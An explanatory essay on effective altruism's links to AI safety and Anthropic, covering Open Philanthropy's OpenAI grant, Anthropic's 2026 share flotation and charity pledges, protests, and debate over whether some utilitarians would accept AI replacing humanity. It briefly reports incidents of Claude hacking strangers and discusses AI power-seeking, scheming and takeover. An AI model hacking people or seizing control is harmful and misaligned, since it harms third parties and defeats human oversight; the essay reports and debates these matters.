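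| Anthropic is a leading source of donations to Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte | Documented donations | An AI company seeks influence in Congress, as its rivals do |

Only the first link shows money from the movement's circle reaching an organiser of the letter. That link is public, since Encode AI lists its supporters on its website and the letter credits both organisations. Still, readers who saw more than a thousand AI employees asking for help might have wanted to know who had brought them together.

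If anything, the link to Roots of Progress counts against the claim it is meant to support, because that institute exists to promote technological progress. American companies may not give directly to candidates for Congress, so the totals listed under a company's name for Lieu and Obernolte come from its employees and its political action committee. Anthropic's leaders have repeatedly said that they do not consider themselves effective altruists.

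None of these links shows a plan made before the July incident, which is what "premeditated" requires. At most they show people with money and shared contacts acting quickly when the news favoured them, which is ordinary political organising that the technology investors also do. The theory also doesn't account for Musk and Altman, who had no obvious reason to help effective altruists. Both run companies that compete with Anthropic, and a board that included people with ties to the movement had fired Altman, who returned five days later.

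A stronger example of the pattern that worries Trump's allies is Humans First, a group that wants the government to examine and approve powerful AI models before release. It grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, and in the spring of 2026 it changed from a cross-party campaign into a conservative one. Its leader, Amy Kremer, helped organise Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. One conservative publisher compared the change to putting a new wrapper on a product. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the group was independent by the time she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz. "I don't know who he is," she said. Her own reasons were stories of chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to take their lives. The critics are right about the group's origins, but those origins don't show that Kremer is acting on anyone else's behalf.

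### Did the campaign work?

There is no sign that the campaign calmed the public. In a *Politico* poll that September, the same month the president was calling the danger a hoax, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Nolan and Forlini write that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. The poll can't confirm this, because nobody had asked the same question shortly before, and many respondents had probably never seen the posts.

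Voters also resisted Trump's message about growth. He had criticised states that refused permits for data centres, which he said made people rich. Political Wire reported that on 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly all 41 local ballot measures on the subject. Opponents of data centres talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the results don't show whether voters feared extinction.

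Attacks on a little-known target can also make it better known. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, got a boost to his campaign when Leading the Future chose him as its first opponent. Effective altruism may have benefited in the same way, but Rethink Priorities' published surveys of how many Americans know about it can't show this, because they were all done before the campaign against it.

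Even Trump's supporters were a divided audience for the campaign. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, had signed Humans First's letter in May, and Josh Hawley had opened his investigation of OpenAI four days before the "Americanism" post. But Basu reports that people inside the AI companies fear the campaign could still lead Americans to hear any warning about catastrophe as opposition to Trump. Republican politicians who worry about catastrophe would then have a strong reason to stop saying so.

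## Why do some people who fear AI distrust effective altruism?

Trump's allies accuse effective altruists of inventing the danger from AGI. Other critics think the danger is real and that effective altruists made it worse by funding and staffing the companies racing to build AGI. These critics also say that people with ties to the movement now own valuable shares in one of those companies, and some suspect that effective altruists wouldn't much mind if AI replaced humanity. Much of the criticism about the companies is true, but the suspicion about replacement fits a few philosophers' arguments much better than it fits the movement.

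### The grant to OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving $30 million over three years for OpenAI's general work, with a board seat for Karnofsky, who would help oversee safety and governance. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. The case for the grant therefore rested on working closely with the company. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment.

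The two organisations were already close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. It also explained that it saw OpenAI as one of the two leading labs largely because of the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked there. The advisers turned out to be right about OpenAI's importance, but a cautious donor would have wanted an independent opinion.

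OpenAI had started in 2015 and had plenty of other income, so critics go too far if they say that effective altruism created it. It is harder to tell whether Karnofsky's seat made the company safer. In 2021 the Amodeis and five colleagues, all of whom had left OpenAI, founded Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) cites former employees who said the group had left mainly because OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Dario Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy, and its partnership with OpenAI had evidently not reassured him.

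Their departure also shows a problem with the strategy. People who think a careful company has to be at the frontier have a reason to start another whenever the existing ones disappoint them, and each new company adds to the race.

### Anthropic's founders

Effective altruism had much more to do with the start of Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who had defended the Singularity Institute in his debate with Karnofsky, led its first investment round, of $124 million, according to Huxiu's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), a hostile Chinese account. Moskovitz and, later, FTX also invested. Nolan reports that most of the early employees came from AI safety, and many from effective altruism.

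Some of Anthropic's founders thought like effective altruists before the movement had a name. Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, remembers discussing with Dario Amodei how to find the charitable causes that could do the most good, during a car journey when both were doctoral students (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). In 2010 Amodei wrote a post for GiveWell's blog about where to give $10,000. He compared a group that prevented tuberculosis in adults with one that vaccinated African children, and reckoned that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, quotes the post and a 2017 wedding website that described Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky as "both excited about effective altruism".

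Both siblings still say they aren't effective altruists, though Dario added in 2023 that he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Shultz thinks they are "full of it". eNCA exaggerates both Dario's role and his denial when it describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days who now denies any link. He was a donor, an adviser and a friend of people who ran its organisations, and he has acknowledged sharing many of its ideas.

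Someone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's critics and defenders needs to know who has funded, advised or married whom. These relationships matter more than whether the people involved call themselves effective altruists, and would be the same if everyone did.

### The case for working inside

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy and came to lead a team that examined the beliefs behind its spending on AI. One early summary of what the team was investigating was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He wrote long reports on whether AI might seek power or scheme against its makers. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude and the "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave. He explains the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), a post he shared with both employers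 before publishing.

His move illustrates the best argument for working at a lab. Outsiders can criticise Claude's constitution, but somebody inside the company has to write it. Anthropic would build Claude whether or not he took the job, and it seems better for the writer to have spent years thinking about how an AI could deceive people. The argument is much weaker for an engineer whose work makes the models more capable.

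Employees also give up some independence. Carlsmith's team at Open Philanthropy had tried to explain its views on AI fully enough that a thoughtful reader could check them without trusting the staff. That is harder at a company with secrets to keep. Carlsmith stressed that he was speaking only for himself, but readers may still wonder what an employee has left out.

Anthropic makes the larger claim that its success improves the behaviour of the whole industry. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted a "race to the top on safety", in which it would show that careful development could pay and other companies would compete to be as careful. Dario Amodei defended this strategy in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety. He said he had repeatedly learned that it works far better when the company using it is at the frontier.

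*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin had listed nine reasons he doubted Anthropic, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Anthropic had also told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration".

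Amodei answered by listing decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic had backed a California law on frontier AI when regulation was unpopular, delayed the release of a powerful model, refused to sell to companies based in China, and fallen out with the Pentagon. He conceded that the company could have handled the letter to Congress better, and defended the new safety policy as necessary for flexibility.

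His list is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but weaker evidence of a race to the top, which depends on how competitors respond. The California law is his best example because it applies to other developers too. Mowshowitz, who admires some of what Anthropic does, thinks people's views of the company depend on how hard they expect alignment to be. A careful company at the frontier is a great help if careful engineering and good intentions can solve alignment, but otherwise it is one more company building something that nobody can control.

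### What the flotation changed

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion. The company, its staff and its founders have all promised money to charity, mostly in shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms, and the table shows the amounts at the offer price.

| Promise | Approximate value at $83 a share | When the money can move | Who receives it |
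|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $70 billion | No timetable yet | Charities and "specific populations" |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | For many, spring 2027 | Charities that employees choose |
| Anthropic's match for those shares | $46 billion | After employees give | The same |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Up to a year after the flotation | Undecided |

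The founders' promise is the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's filing describes it as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put the founders' combined holdings at about $99 billion before the flotation. At the offer price, those holdings were worth $140 billion. If the founders give away the promised 80%, they will still have $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each.

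Nobody knows how much of this will reach effective altruism's causes. The company's own gifts so far don't look much like the movement's. They include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco, with some of the first money going to a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. At least one founder plans to give to a government savings scheme for American children, according to Pollard.

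Employees are a better prospect, as about half of them take part in the company's giving programme. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo expects employees with ties to effective altruism to support causes that other philanthropists overlook, such as wild animals. If a tenth of the employees' shares and the company's match went to causes the movement favours, those causes would receive $6.6 billion, more than three times what all EA funders gave in 2025.

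Employees who give their shares away still have a conflict of interest. Anthropic adds three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee pledges, so a pledge worth $1 million becomes $4 million for charity. If a new law slowed AI development and halved the share price, the charity would lose $2 million. Someone who has promised that money for malaria nets might find this harder to accept than a personal loss. Each $1 on Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.6 billion to charity, counting the employees' pledges, the match and the Public Benefit Fund.

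The conflict will ease for donors who sell their shares, but many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring. Until then, their giving depends on the company's success while Congress is deciding how strictly to regulate it. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. There are thousands of these employees, but they all hold the same stock, so a crash could take away much of their funding at once, as FTX's failure did in 2022.

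Other critics doubt that Anthropic can keep its promises to the public once it has shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, on which Matheny once sat, can still intervene over safety, for example by delaying a model. But the founders have a large say over the board. Tangermann's *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who points out that the trustees don't make day-to-day decisions and has little hope that they will govern the company effectively. At the IPO, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

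### The break with Anthropic

More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and police arrested about four. Some protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own more capable successor without human help. Others were worried about a financial bubble, so not everyone there feared extinction. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that the protesters included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal.

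A hundred protesters could easily be unrepresentative, but Nolan also described prominent people in AI safety who had once counted Anthropic as an ally and now saw it as a threat. Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards said that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew thought it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His account of their views is secondhand, and he used to work for a competitor, OpenAI. But their reasoning is easy to follow. If nobody can yet control a superintelligence, the greatest danger comes from whichever company is likely to build one first, however good its intentions.

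The quarrel also weakens the theory that effective altruists and Anthropic are running a joint campaign. A month earlier, the Stanford Review had cited Adler's career and political donations as evidence of such a campaign.

### Would effective altruists let AI replace humanity?

On the day of the flotation, Connor Williams added a philosophical criticism to the financial one in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026). Williams thinks the movement is "too open to handing the future to AI" and wants humanists to take the lead instead. Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, had made the philosophical case in September in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), published by AI Frontiers.

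Hendrycks starts from total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome has the largest sum of pleasure minus suffering, whichever beings feel them. If AI systems became sentient and could get far more pleasure than people from the same electricity, every resource that people used would make the total smaller than it could be. The theory would then seem to recommend giving everything to the machines.

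Suppose there are 100 units of resources, each of which can give AIs 1,000 points of wellbeing or humans one point. If humans die out and AIs take everything, the total is 100,000. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have described a compromise in which AIs get 99.99% and humans get the rest, which here would total about 99,990. If humans keep half, the total is only 50,050.

The compromise gives up so little that even a strict utilitarian has almost no reason to want humans gone, and slight doubt about the theory would be enough reason to keep them. But human survival also has almost no value by the same calculation. A strict utilitarian should therefore prefer a world run by AIs, even with a high chance that they kill everyone, to a world in which humans keep half. Hendrycks fears this kind of choice. For example, the public might vote to keep humans in charge, and a utilitarian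 at an AI company might release a system to overrule them.

One effective altruist, in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, called the article well informed and thought the movement needed an answer to it. Others replied that AIs might feel nothing, or might suffer. They also argued that a misaligned AI would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of anyone's happiness, so even a person who wanted a universe of blissful machines would have to solve alignment first. This gives such a person good reason to oppose reckless development, but it doesn't show that they would protect humans once alignment was solved.

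Another reader objected that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as a refutation, when slave owners would also have found the conclusions of impartial concern for others unwelcome. Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, which gives more weight to people one is more closely connected to. Readers worried that it could excuse favouring one's own sex or race, though he denies that it supports racism.

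The evidence that leading effective altruists want humans replaced is weak. Hendrycks names the Amodeis, Karnofsky and Amanda Askell, but his evidence about them is mostly who lived with or married whom, and he concedes that perhaps none of them endorses extinction. He also cites Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher who guesses that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior. Critch's guess is about the whole industry, most of which has nothing to do with effective altruism.

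His better examples are writers. Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", which he thinks are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a think tank, has written that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, though he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy. Bostrom's institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished the loss of all intelligent life that began on Earth from the loss of humans alone, which implies the second could be less bad. So some people in or near the movement do take AI rule seriously, and a few think it might be better.

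Effective altruism doesn't commit its members to this view. MacAskill's definition counts everyone's wellbeing equally only when comparing worlds that contain the same people, and the case for replacement requires comparing worlds with entirely different populations. The movement has also spent a lot of money trying to prevent human extinction. Enthusiasm for replacing humanity is easier to find among accelerationists. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession". According to openparliament.ca, Krueger described a similar outlook when he told Canadian MPs that some people in the industry see AI as the next step in evolution.

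### Disowning the name

The name "effective altruism" has also become a liability, so many people in AI safety now avoid the movement. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* observes that scandals, especially the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, led many effective altruists to renounce the label while keeping the ideas. Some groups have changed their names and now present themselves as working on AI safety or AI security. There is a respectable case for this, since a coalition to regulate AI needs conservatives, trade unions and parents worried about chatbots, and they should be able to join without taking a position on other effective altruist causes, such as shrimp welfare.

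Some members of the effective altruism movement think it is a mistake to disparage the movement, as opposed to just keeping quiet about it. The grants and past jobs that connect AI safety to effective altruism are easy to find, so people in AI safety who disparage the movement also discredit part of their own field's history. They might also lose sight of their purpose. An organisation that plays down extinction to gain influence may hire people who never cared about extinction, and once it has the influence, its staff may no longer want to use it as planned. MacAskill complains in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that much of the movement adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX.

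Disowning effective altruism doesn't seem to protect a company much from being linked to it, either. Dario Amodei's denial in 2023 didn't stop Hegseth from tying Anthropic to the movement in 2026.
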